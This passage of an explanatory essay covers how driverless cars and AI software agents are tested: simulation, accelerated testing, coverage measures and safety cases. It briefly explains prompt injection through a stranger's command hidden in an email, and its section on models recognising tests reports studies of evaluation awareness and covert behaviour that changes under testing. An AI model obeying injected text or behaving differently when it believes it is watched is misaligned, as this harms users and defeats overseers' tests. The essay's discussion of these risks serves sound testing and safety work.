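Carmakers have never had to drive 275 million miles before selling a new conventional model. They claim that its brakes, steering and airbags work, and the buyer does the driving. Kalra and Paddock explain that such parts are much simpler than an autonomous vehicle and that engineers can recreate their operating conditions in a laboratory. To test a curtain airbag, for example, engineers measure how fast it inflates at different temperatures and then run some crash tests.

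No individual driver provides such proof either, because someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 23,000 years to cover 275 million miles. But regulators can rely on the record of human drivers as a group. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or 275 million about every 50 minutes. The rate of traffic deaths is high but well measured, and it changes little when a manufacturer introduces a new model, because the same people drive it.

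Conventional models also change gradually. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers improve a trusted design in small steps, test the new parts under more stress than they will undergo in use, and rely on experience with the rest. A carmaker can fit a stronger brake disc and compare it with the old one on a test rig. Software has no single measure of stress that a tester can increase in the same way.

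Littlewood and Strigini note that even aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours excluded software faults. A driverless car's developer, by contrast, has to support a claim about the driving itself, and each major update changes part of the software that drives every car in the fleet.

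## How far can simulation fill the gaps?

A major update can make the miles a fleet has already driven less reliable as evidence of how its cars will drive, but the developer can test the new software in a simulator before using it to carry passengers. In this respect an autonomous car is easier to test than a human-driven one, because engineers can copy and reset the software that makes the decisions.

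### Testing software instead of drivers

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that at least 90 percent of drivers can cope with a certain steering fault in a conventional car. For 95 percent confidence, it needs 29 randomly chosen drivers who all succeed, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That result would cover only one fault on one road. Each driver can give only one usable result, because someone whose steering has just pulled sideways will grip the wheel harder the next time. Keeping the test safe also makes it less like a real emergency. ISO (2020), in guidance on how drivers take over from automation, calls this the "realism-to-safety trade-off".

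The developer of a driverless car can test the same software that will drive the car. Engineers can trigger the fault at 10,000 combinations of speed, bend and road surface, and no run affects the next. If the car crashes, they can restart the simulation two seconds before impact, change one detail and see whether it mattered. Once they have fixed the software, they can update every car in the fleet. Anything the 29 drivers may learn from their test will not pass to millions of other drivers.

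Developers can also run many tests at once. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes testing autonomous trains, aircraft and cars in parallel on cloud computers, with only some of the tests run on the real vehicle. In February 2026, Waymo reported nearly 200 million miles without a driver on real roads and billions of miles in simulation (Waymo, 2026).

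Realistic simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, so simulating billions of miles does not by itself solve the exposure problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, consider it impractical to measure safety by mileage alone, even in a simulator.

### How accelerated testing works

Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, then corrects the results for their real frequency. Suppose a driverless car's only weakness is handling dangerous cut-ins, when another car swerves into its lane just ahead. In natural traffic, a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in a fifth of these cases, so its crash rate is one in 50,000 trips. To measure that rate to within about 20 percent, testers need about 96 crashes, which would take 4.8 million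 simulated trips if cut-ins occurred at their natural frequency.

Testers can instead make the cut-in happen on half of all simulated trips. In 1,000 trips there will be about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The cut-in is 5,000 times as common as in natural traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 trips, and it is about as precise as the one from 4.8 million trips in natural traffic.

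Statisticians call this importance sampling. If a simulated trip *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in natural traffic and *q*(*x*) in the accelerated version, a crash on that trip has a weight of *P*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*), and:

crash rate ≈ sum of the weights of all crashes ÷ number of trips

This estimate is correct on average as long as every crash that could happen in natural traffic can also happen in the accelerated version.

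A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the testers have made the wrong events more common. Suppose the same car also crashes on one in 10,000 ordinary trips, perhaps because it misreads a certain junction. Its true crash rate is about one in 8,300. The accelerated test includes only about 500 ordinary trips, so there is a 95 percent chance that none of them ends in such a crash and the testers again report one in 50,000. If one of them does, that crash gets a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to about one in 500.

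Testers therefore need a good way to predict which events are dangerous. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) multiply how often a manoeuvre occurs in natural traffic by how much it would endanger the car under test. They use the result to select at most one other vehicle at each moment and make its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles keep driving naturally, since most accidents involve only a few vehicles.

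### From 25 million tests to 156

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability that the selected vehicle would make its dangerous move. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Such training usually fails for this task because most moments are uneventful, so they removed those moments from the training data. In one experiment, these made up 99.3 percent of the time steps.

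They then compared how many tests it took to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30 percent:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Accelerated | Fewer tests by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
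| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Feng and colleagues also checked the reweighting for the two-lane highway by running 234 million tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million accelerated tests. The raw crash rate was about 1.6 in 10 million in the natural tests and 3.2 in 1,000 in the accelerated ones. After reweighting, the accelerated results matched the natural ones to within the precision of the tests, both overall and for each type of crash.

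In the track tests, a physical Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among simulated traffic. These experiments show that the method can work with a real car, but they give much weaker evidence that its estimate is accurate, because nobody could run 25 million track tests to check it.

Even the brute-force check compared one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because, on average, it gives the same crash rate as the simulator's own natural traffic. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, both figures will be too low. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that such methods commonly rely on simplified models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

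### A later test with more realistic human errors

In October 2026, some of the same researchers extended the work. Simulated drivers based on recorded traffic may not crash as often as real ones, because the recordings contain so few crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore made each simulated driver occasionally and briefly ignore one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjusted the frequency of these errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix of real crashes.

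The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned the drivers' errors to real crash statistics, so the close match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. It also provides little evidence about how people behave around a driverless car.

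Liu and colleagues then ran Autoware through about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers had bypassed its perception software and given it the exact position of everything around it, so these crashes came from its decisions. In a separate test of 14 basic driving skills, it passed only six. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, as in Tempe, it collided in 79 percent of cases.

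The laps also exposed a fault that testers would have struggled to find with a fixed list of scenarios. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position relative to Autoware's car, the software tried to plan a new path and got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator used for these laps, argues that traffic that reacts to each car can expose weaknesses specific to that car, and this fault supports that argument. Autoware also stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights, but its manual already listed this limitation.

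The method may be poor at finding mistakes that a human driver would never make. Liu and colleagues judge which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. If the real car handles a situation badly but people find it easy, nothing in the method makes the simulator produce that situation more often. The misread junction in the earlier example is this kind of mistake, and the accelerated test would probably miss it.

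The test of basic skills instead relies on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Its designers therefore certify a skill at 95 percent confidence if the car passes every sampled case. They allow for some risk by placing harder cases closer together. But Li and colleagues found autopilots that failed easier cases after passing harder ones, so testers would need to check this assumption for each system before relying on the 95 percent figure.

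### Is the simulation realistic, and did it produce the requested test?

For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (2022), Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues interviewed 13 testing experts from industry and research. Eleven said it was hard to create the situation they wanted to test, because the vehicle may avoid it or behave unexpectedly. The log may then show a completed test with no collision, even though the vehicle never faced the intended danger.

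Several experts also doubted that simulators were realistic enough. One asked when anyone can trust a simulation result, and knew of nobody who would guarantee that a simulator made real vehicle tests unnecessary. Rain is particularly hard to simulate because it affects cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) differently, and a simulator has to reproduce each effect. The experts also considered other drivers difficult to model. Simulators have improved since 2022, but developers still have to show that a simulator is accurate enough for each use.

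Eder and colleagues explain that regulators will want evidence that a simulator is a trustworthy replica before they accept its results towards certification. Their example of a controller for an autonomous freight train shows how much a simplified model can leave out. The controller can only accelerate, coast or brake. With so few outputs, and under stated assumptions about the code, testers can choose a set of tests that any faulty version would fail. But the controller receives obstacles as a single yes-or-no signal, so the tests can show that the train brakes when the signal is "yes", not that its sensors would detect a fallen tree.

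### Counting only tests that really happened

Developers have begun to use world models, AI models that generate a car's surroundings as it drives, often including what its cameras see. World models make unusual scenes easy to request but test results harder to interpret. A model may produce a dry afternoon when the tester asked for a rainy night, or make the car brake for something that could not exist.

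*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting coverage in three stages. A condition is requested if the tester asked for it, realised if it appeared in the simulation, and valid if the run is also plausible and not a duplicate. If a tester requests 20 conditions, 16 appear and 12 of those have valid runs, a developer would report 100 percent coverage by counting requested conditions, 80 percent by counting realised ones and 60 percent by counting valid ones.

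Cui and colleagues first applied this to 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim. They judged 230 to be genuine failures of the driving system and 299 to be genuinely dangerous but without a confirmed failure. The other 690, or 57 percent, were artefacts, in which the simulator itself caused the apparent danger. For example, a car might brake hard because two road segments on the map do not connect. The number of genuine failures equals the number of collisions in the data, so the artefacts all seem to have been cases of hard braking. They therefore do not directly undermine the crash rate that Liu and colleagues measured with the same simulator.

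The researchers then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events for a tester to use as evidence:

| Choice of events | Coverage | Genuine failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Widest coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone mostly picked artefacts, while selecting for risk alone found failures in only a narrow range of situations. WM-Cov did well on both coverage and risk, but its score includes a penalty for artefacts, which largely explains the zero in the last column. The comparison shows that labelling artefacts is useful if the labels are correct.

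To check the labels, Cui and colleagues reviewed a sample of 141 events. The artefact labels agreed completely, but only 41 percent of all labels matched exactly, mainly because of disagreements over which failures were duplicates. The number of distinct failures is therefore less certain than the number of artefacts. Independent reviewers might also distinguish real dangers from artefacts differently.

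Another experiment used DriveArena, a simulator that includes a world model. The researchers requested 360 short drives with two AI driving systems, in conditions such as rain at night and cyclists in fog. Of these requests, 304 produced complete runs and 56 produced partial ones. Runs were complete for 174 of the 180 five-second requests, but for only 130 of the 180 requests for 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15, the simulator produced records but the driving system never responded, so a tester who counted requests would have wrongly included those 15 as tests of the system's driving.

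Even a complete run might not have contained the requested weather. Cui and colleagues did not independently check how well the generated images matched their requests, and they do not present the 304 runs as evidence of visual realism. Their experiment shows why testers should keep separate counts, but not how often world models produce convincing rain.

They also propose that testers stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, no required condition is missing, and artefacts are rare. On a set of events constructed for the purpose, the researchers met these criteria after 66 runs, compared with 109 when they chose runs for coverage alone. The rule can save effort on common failures, but 66 runs will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

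### A standard for simulators

Regulators need a way to decide which simulators to trust, especially now that UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506:2026 gives regulators a common method. ISO (2026) dates its publication to 7 October, and Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported it on 5 November. Researchers from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work.

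Under the standard, assessors examine how well a simulator performs, how its builders developed it, and how testers use it. Suppose a simulator once predicted braking distances on dry roads accurately. If its builders later changed the tyre model without checking the simulator again, the development process would be at fault. If a manufacturer used the dry-road results to support a claim about braking on ice, the manufacturer would be using the simulator wrongly, even if it worked perfectly.

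The standard covers closed-loop tests and open-loop ones, in which the system's actions do not affect what it meets next. ISO's abstract for the draft also mentions tests that combine simulation with a real vehicle, as Feng and colleagues did on their tracks. The standard does not cover validating individual models, such as a simulated radar, or the safety of the driving system itself. A manufacturer could therefore have a qualified simulator and still need separate evidence that its virtual radar behaves like a real one.

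The standard may also need updating for world models. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driverless car developer that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looked forward to seeing it cover "the latest advances in simulation methods".

### Factors that nobody put in the simulator

Simulation works best for situations whose parts its builders understand and have measured, such as the positions, speeds and timing of other vehicles. Testers can try thousands of gaps in traffic at a junction and repeat them all after each update. They may also find faults that nobody expected, like the one at the roundabout. But that fault arose from a roundabout, two cars and a driver who edged forward, all of which were already in the simulator.

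More simulation would not have predicted the courier robot's slide on snow-covered grass if the simulator's builders had assumed that grass always provides good grip, because the simulated robot would have stopped safely in every run. Feng and colleagues varied the behaviour of other road users and the shape of the road but not the weather, so their tests could not reveal a weakness in snow.

Reweighting cannot correct for conditions that the simulator leaves out. If the builders leave out snow, every situation with snow has a probability of zero in the simulator's natural traffic, so it would get a weight of zero even if testers added it to the accelerated version. The mathematical guarantee applies only to crashes that can happen in the simulated world.

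Simulations can also leave out relevant human behaviour. If a simulator treats highway patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, a driverless car could overtake officers who are holding back traffic during a traffic break and still pass the test because it hit nothing.

World models could reduce this gap because they can generate scenes a company's cars have never encountered. A Waymo spokeswoman, quoted by TTNews, said that the data collected on the road limits traditional simulators, while the company's new world model can "explore situations that were never directly observed by our fleet". Such a model might produce snow-covered grass even if no engineer had thought of it. But the developer would have no fleet recordings to show whether the generated snow was as slippery as real snow or produced the same lidar returns.

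Developers can look for factors missing from a simulator by using it to predict the results of real tests before they run them. If a robot slides ten metres further on a real lawn than predicted, they know the simulator is wrong, even if they don't know why. They can make this comparison only on lawns where they have tested the robot.

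## Does the same difficulty arise for software agents?

A software agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and using digital tools over many steps, such as searching a mailbox, opening web pages and paying for goods. Testing one raises many of the same problems as testing a driverless car, because it also makes decisions that a person used to make. Its environment is entirely digital, however, so its developers do not have to predict physical motion, such as how far something slides on a lawn.

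### What the person at the keyboard checked

Testers of an ordinary email program check that a search finds the right messages and that clicking "send" sends one copy to the right address. If a message says that a supplier's bank details have changed, the program only has to display it, and the reader decides whether it looks suspicious. The same person notices when a shop has added a subscription to the basket, stops if the total is wrong, and phones a colleague if a request is unclear. The software's tests do not cover these human checks, just as a car's tests do not cover its driver's.

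A software agent that reads email, browses the web and makes purchases on its own has a weakness that few people share. Its language model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of an email as text, so it may obey a command that a stranger has written into the email. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

Developers can bring a person back into the process by making the agent ask for approval before it does anything risky. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agents. In 148 of them the model could run commands on the host computer, and 137 of those had some kind of approval or authorisation control. But projects did not always apply their controls to every way of taking the same action, so an agent might need permission to delete a file with one tool but not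 with another. Of the 157 projects, 87.3 percent had conventional tests, but only eight (5.1 percent) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Dai and colleagues counted what was visible in each project's files and did not check whether the controls worked.

As with remote assistants for driverless cars, testers then have to check that the agent asks the user when it should and that the user's answers are reliable. A user who has approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

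### One purchase, many possible runs

Suppose a user tells an agent to order the printer ink that Sam asked for, for under £40. Even a short list of what could vary gives a tester plenty to do:

| What varies | Examples | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | "Order Sam's ink, £40 at most"; "Sam needs ink, keep it under £40" | 10 |
| Mailbox | one request from Sam; two that conflict; one with a stranger's instructions in it | 3 |
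| The agent's memory | empty; a favourite shop; an old address; a printer Sam no longer has | 4 |
| The shop's website | ink in stock; out of stock; price rises at checkout; page fails after payment | 4 |

These make 10 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 480 starting situations. If the agent then makes six choices, each among three plausible tools or actions, it can take 3⁶ = 729 routes from each situation, or about 350,000 in total. Most differences between routes are harmless, such as whether the agent checks its memory before or after the mailbox, but some are not. For example, if the page fails after payment, an agent that tries again without first looking for a confirmation email may buy the ink twice.

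Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may take a different route each time it runs from the same starting situation. If the agent pays twice in one run out of 50, a single test will miss the fault 98 percent of the time. By the exposure formula for vehicle miles, testers would need about 150 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in one starting situation is no higher than one in 50. Testing all 480 starting situations this way would take about 72,000 runs.

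Those results might not stay valid for long. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, give the hypothetical example of a home agent that turns on the lights when someone says "It's too dark to read." The supplier of the underlying language model then makes an unannounced update, and the agent sometimes asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on instead. The developer of a driverless car, by contrast, knows when it has retrained its own network. Both of the home agent's responses are also reasonable, so a test oracle that requires one exact reply would fail acceptable runs.

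### No accepted standard for "enough"

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) concludes that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". It argues that statement and branch coverage do not capture how agent runs differ, such as in their choice of tools, use of memory and order of steps. Practitioners rely on informal criteria instead. They test the unusual cases they can think of, design tests from their knowledge of the business, read a sample of run logs, group similar user queries and test some from each group, or set an acceptable failure rate. Each team decides for itself how much testing is enough, so testing is hard to compare across projects.

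The paper is mainly a research agenda, and it draws these criteria from an earlier study of agent applications that Pan led. It also cites that study for the finding that only 7 to 8 percent of tests in open-source agent projects address requirements such as security, speed or recovery from failures. Other surveys of what developers test are consistent with the claim that no standard exists, though this is hard to prove. Hasan and colleagues examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70 percent of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows, less than 5 percent to the language model's planning, and about 1 percent to prompts, the written instructions given to the model. They studied unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, so they would have missed developers who evaluate the whole agent in other ways.

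Developers have also neglected code that they could test by ordinary means. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied the conventional software around the language model in ten widely used agents. They concentrated on the code that handles the model's output, for example by turning a reply into a command. Existing tests executed an average of 44 percent of this code's lines and 41 percent of its branches, and caught 33.6 percent of the artificial faults the researchers planted in it. Line coverage ranged from 5 percent in one agent to 93 percent in another.

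Xiong and colleagues then built a program that generates tests for this code, and it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from testing that could be done but hasn't been. Still, the program detected only 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, though the best existing test generator detected two.

### What could testers count instead?

The simplest proposal is to measure the share of an agent's tools that its tests use. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent has ten tools and its tests use three, so its tool coverage is 0.30. This figure does not reflect how the agent uses each tool, so one trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones. *AgentAssay* therefore adds four more measures, for paths, states, boundaries and models.

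**Prompt coverage** is the share of requirements in a prompt that at least one test covers. To measure it, Tambon and colleagues split the prompt into separate requirements and ask a language model whether a test is consistent with the prompt. They then artificially increase the model's attention to one requirement. If the model becomes clearly more confident that the test fits, they count that requirement as covered.

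They evaluated this on short programs that language models had written from prompts. Higher prompt coverage went with better fault detection even among test sets of the same size, though the gain varied a lot. With three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by between 7 and 39 percentage points, depending on the set of problems and the model that measured coverage. They also asked a language model to add tests for 156 faulty programs, guided by either kind of coverage:

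| Faults detected | Guided by code coverage | Guided by prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 88 programs from HumanEval+ | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| 68 programs from LiveCodeBench | 23.5% | 57.4% |

Some of this advantage may come from the set-up. For code coverage, the model was given the faulty program with its unexecuted lines marked, and it may have copied the program's mistakes into the expected answers, as the models in Hamidi and colleagues' study tended to do. Its tests triggered 61.4 percent of the HumanEval+ faults but detected fewer than a third of those. Code coverage also found nine faults that prompt coverage missed. More importantly for agents, Tambon and colleagues tested finished programs, not an agent that reads a prompt and acts on it, so their results do not show that prompt coverage would catch an agent that pays twice.

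**Skill test adequacy** concerns agents at work more directly. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen et al., 2026) lists every operation that a skill prescribes, including choices the user must make and recovery after a failure. Each test specifies a prompt, the starting state of the user's resources and the decisions the user will make. The score is the share of operations that at least one test is expected to exercise.

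In one example, an agent must put an application online. It checks for a suitable private network, asks the user whether to reuse it or create a new one, deploys the application and confirms that people can reach it. A test in which a network exists and the user chooses to reuse it covers four of the six operations, or 67 percent. It leaves out choosing a new network and creating it. Adding a second test in which the user chooses a new network would bring coverage to 100 percent.

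Alibaba Cloud, where Si and colleagues work, requires a score of at least 80 percent before a skill can advance to the next stage of testing. Of the first 157 skills it assessed, 57 scored lower, although the median was 91.3 percent. The process clearly finds gaps in tests, but Si and colleagues did not measure whether filling those gaps found more faults. The score also depends on what the agent should do under the instructions, not on a record of what it did, so an agent could skip an operation in every run and the operation would still count as covered.

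Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, did measure fault detection in systems where several agents share the work. One of their examples is an airline service in which one agent directs requests, one answers questions and one changes seats. Tests of its workflow must cover 13 items: three agents to reach, two permitted tool uses to make, four hand-overs between agents to follow, and four forbidden tool uses to try.

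Kahani and Bagherzadeh planted 1,084 faults in ten such workflows and ran the agents 29,601 times, running each test three times and taking the majority result. Tests that covered every item caught all the faults. The best of three ordinary test sets, which imitated a developer's quick checks, scored 0.717 out of 1 for detecting changes in how the agents worked together and 0.559 for detecting forbidden tool calls. The ordinary sets were worst at detecting removed restrictions, scoring 0.19 to 0.28. If the agent that answers questions loses the rule against changing seats, most customers still get the right answer, so a test of whether the task succeeded will pass.

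The perfect score is limited evidence for the coverage measure, because the researchers planted faults in the same agents, tools and permissions that the measure lists. They present full coverage as an upper bound for comparison, and the results don't show how well it would find faults outside the list. The low scores of the ordinary tests are more informative, because they show that tests of task success can miss many permission faults.

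Testers can count the items in prompts, skills and workflows because somebody has written down what the agent should do. None of these includes a stranger's instruction in Sam's email, so an agent could follow every prescribed operation in the tests and still obey that instruction in use.

### Failures that appear only at scale

A popular language model can handle a million times as many queries in a day as its testers ran in a month, a gap that is rare for conventional machines. If a model does something dangerous in one query out of ten million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it, but a billion queries would produce about 100 cases.

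In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from small tests in which none occur. They estimate the probability that each query would make the model misbehave, instead of recording only whether it did. For a specific output, they can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Otherwise they estimate it by running the same query many times. Most queries are very unlikely to cause misbehavior, and the few most likely to cause it often account for most of the risk.

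The forecast depends on how quickly the worst probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 percent begin at a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst 0.1 percent at about one in 32,000 (10⁻⁴·⁵). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues assume, it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 3.4 and then 2.5. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 340 attempts. In practice they fit a line to the ten highest results on a transformed scale:

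score = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises in a straight line with ln *n*

Here *p* is the probability for the worst query expected among *n* queries. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

They tested it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but this is quite different from observing what an agent does.

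A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast can still warn a developer whose tests have all passed. Its main weakness is the assumption that later queries will be like the test queries. People who want to misuse a model change their requests until something works, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The experiments also went no further than 1,000 times the size of the test. Developers also have to name the behaviour first, such as paying twice, so they can't forecast how often an agent will do something nobody has thought of.

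### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often recognise tests without being designed to. A brake cannot distinguish a test track from a road, and Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests only because engineers had programmed them to. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. They calculated how often a model would give a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest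 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than the same company's older ones.

This shows what models can do when asked, but not that they notice tests unprompted or act differently if they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one evaluation, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evidence on behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of the models they studied.

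The mere possibility that an agent recognises a test can be enough to undermine it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Being in a test is another condition that may affect an agent's behaviour, like the wording and the state of the mailbox. Testers can vary the other conditions but not this one, because every run is a test. They can make tests look more like real use, for example by copying real conversations, and measure how often models still identify them as tests. If a model can still tell the difference, testing more combinations of the other conditions does not fill this gap in coverage.

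### Where agents are easier to test than vehicles

Software agent tests are easy to repeat. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's 29,601 runs required no track, safety driver or dummy pedestrian. A tester can restore the same mailbox before every run and start many copies at once. If the agent will use the company's own ordering software, the tester can install a second copy of it, which reproduces the original more faithfully than simulated rain reproduces real rain. Copying works less well for the websites of outside shops and banks, which may change overnight.

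Testers can also replace the language model with fixed replies, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes. The rest of the software then receives the same input every time, so a failure is easy to reproduce. Such tests check how the software handles a reply, but not whether the model would give that reply.

The greatest advantage may be the record of each run. Huo and colleagues point out that developers can log every tool call, every result and the model's written reasoning. A car's log contains only what its sensors detected and its software's interpretation, which can be wrong, as in the Tempe crash. An agent's log can contain the exact text of every email and web page it received. Developers could turn what they see in these logs into automatic tests, but seldom do, according to Huo and colleagues. They could also compare logs from real use with logs from tests,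 and might find that agents often use two tools together that no test combined, though only after the agents had done so for real users.

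## What do regulators and military testers accept in place of complete coverage?

Whoever approves a driverless car has to decide how much evidence is enough before it carries passengers, because logs from real use come too late for the first people a failure affects. Nobody can list every situation the car could meet, so they cannot demand complete coverage. Instead, regulators increasingly accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer must explain why its tests are enough for the places and conditions in which the car will drive.

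### From fixed tests to an argument

For a fixed test, the regulator chooses the method and the pass mark. This works for brakes because a few measurements represent how they perform in other conditions. But no short list of traffic scenarios can represent an autonomous car's decisions, and a developer who knew the list could tune the software to pass the test.

With a safety case, the developer makes a claim about the car and chooses the evidence for it, and the regulator looks for weaknesses. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with "a single, bright-line performance metric".

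Suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle on a four-kilometre route, at up to 30 km/h, in daylight, without snow or heavy rain. The developer claims that the shuttle does not put people who cross its path at unreasonable risk. It might divide that claim into four smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's list of crossing situations is nearly complete | Video of 10,000 crossings on the route, with two types of situation that appeared only once | Events outside the filming period, such as the summer fair |
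| The shuttle detects people in time | Results for 5,000 people on the route, grouped by clothing, light and distance | People who look unlike anyone in the recordings |
| It gives way to people it has detected | 3,000 simulated crossings without a failure | Real pedestrians may behave differently |
| The simulator predicts how the shuttle stops | 60 track tests, all within half a metre of the prediction | Wet leaves, which the track did not have |

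The video supports the first claim fairly well. By the Good-Turing estimate, about one crossing in 5,000 will be of a type not yet on the list. If 200 people a day cross in front of the shuttle, a new type will appear about every 25 days.

The simulated crossings are weaker evidence than they look. The exposure formula shows that 3,000 crossings without a failure establish, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 crossings. At 200 crossings a day, that limit would allow an average of one failure every five days. To lower it to one failure in about 14 years, the developer would need 3 million failure-free simulated crossings and a simulator realistic enough for such a rare failure to occur.

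Once the gaps are in writing, the town can deal with some of them. It can suspend the service during the fair and have the road swept in autumn. It may also decide that there is too little evidence about giving way and refuse permission until the developer has more.

A safety case can still be persuasive and wrong, as Boeing's assessment of MCAS was, because the developer writes the argument and picks the evidence. Simulation evidence also has limits. According to a University of York guide to testing highly automated driving, simulation can show that a system copes with conditions that engineers already know might make it misbehave, but is less suited to arguing that the system will cope with unknown ones. The guide therefore expects that developers will always need some tests with real vehicles, including on open roads.

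### Restricting where and when the system works

The shuttle's developer has an easier task than someone who wants to sell a car for all roads, because the shuttle has a narrow operational design domain (ODD). If the service needs only two of the five levels of each of ten factors, the number of combinations falls from 9.8 million to 1,024.

A low speed limit also makes perception easier to test. A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 91 metres from 100 km/h. The shuttle's developer can therefore concentrate on testing whether the network detects people at short range, where they fill more of the image.

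The restriction works only if the developer can enforce it. An operator can exclude snow by keeping the shuttle in its garage, but it cannot stop people from crossing outside a crosswalk. A regulator should therefore reject an ODD that leaves out awkward behaviour by other people. Otherwise Uber could have said the Tempe crash fell outside its system's intended conditions.

Each limit also needs its own tests. If heavy rain starts halfway along the route, the shuttle has to detect it and stop somewhere safe. If there are ten limits and the shuttle might reach each one at 50 places, the developer has 500 exits from the ODD to consider. A vehicle that fails to detect an exit will keep driving in conditions its safety case does not cover, like the vehicle that mistook a flooded road for a wet one.

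### The first global rules

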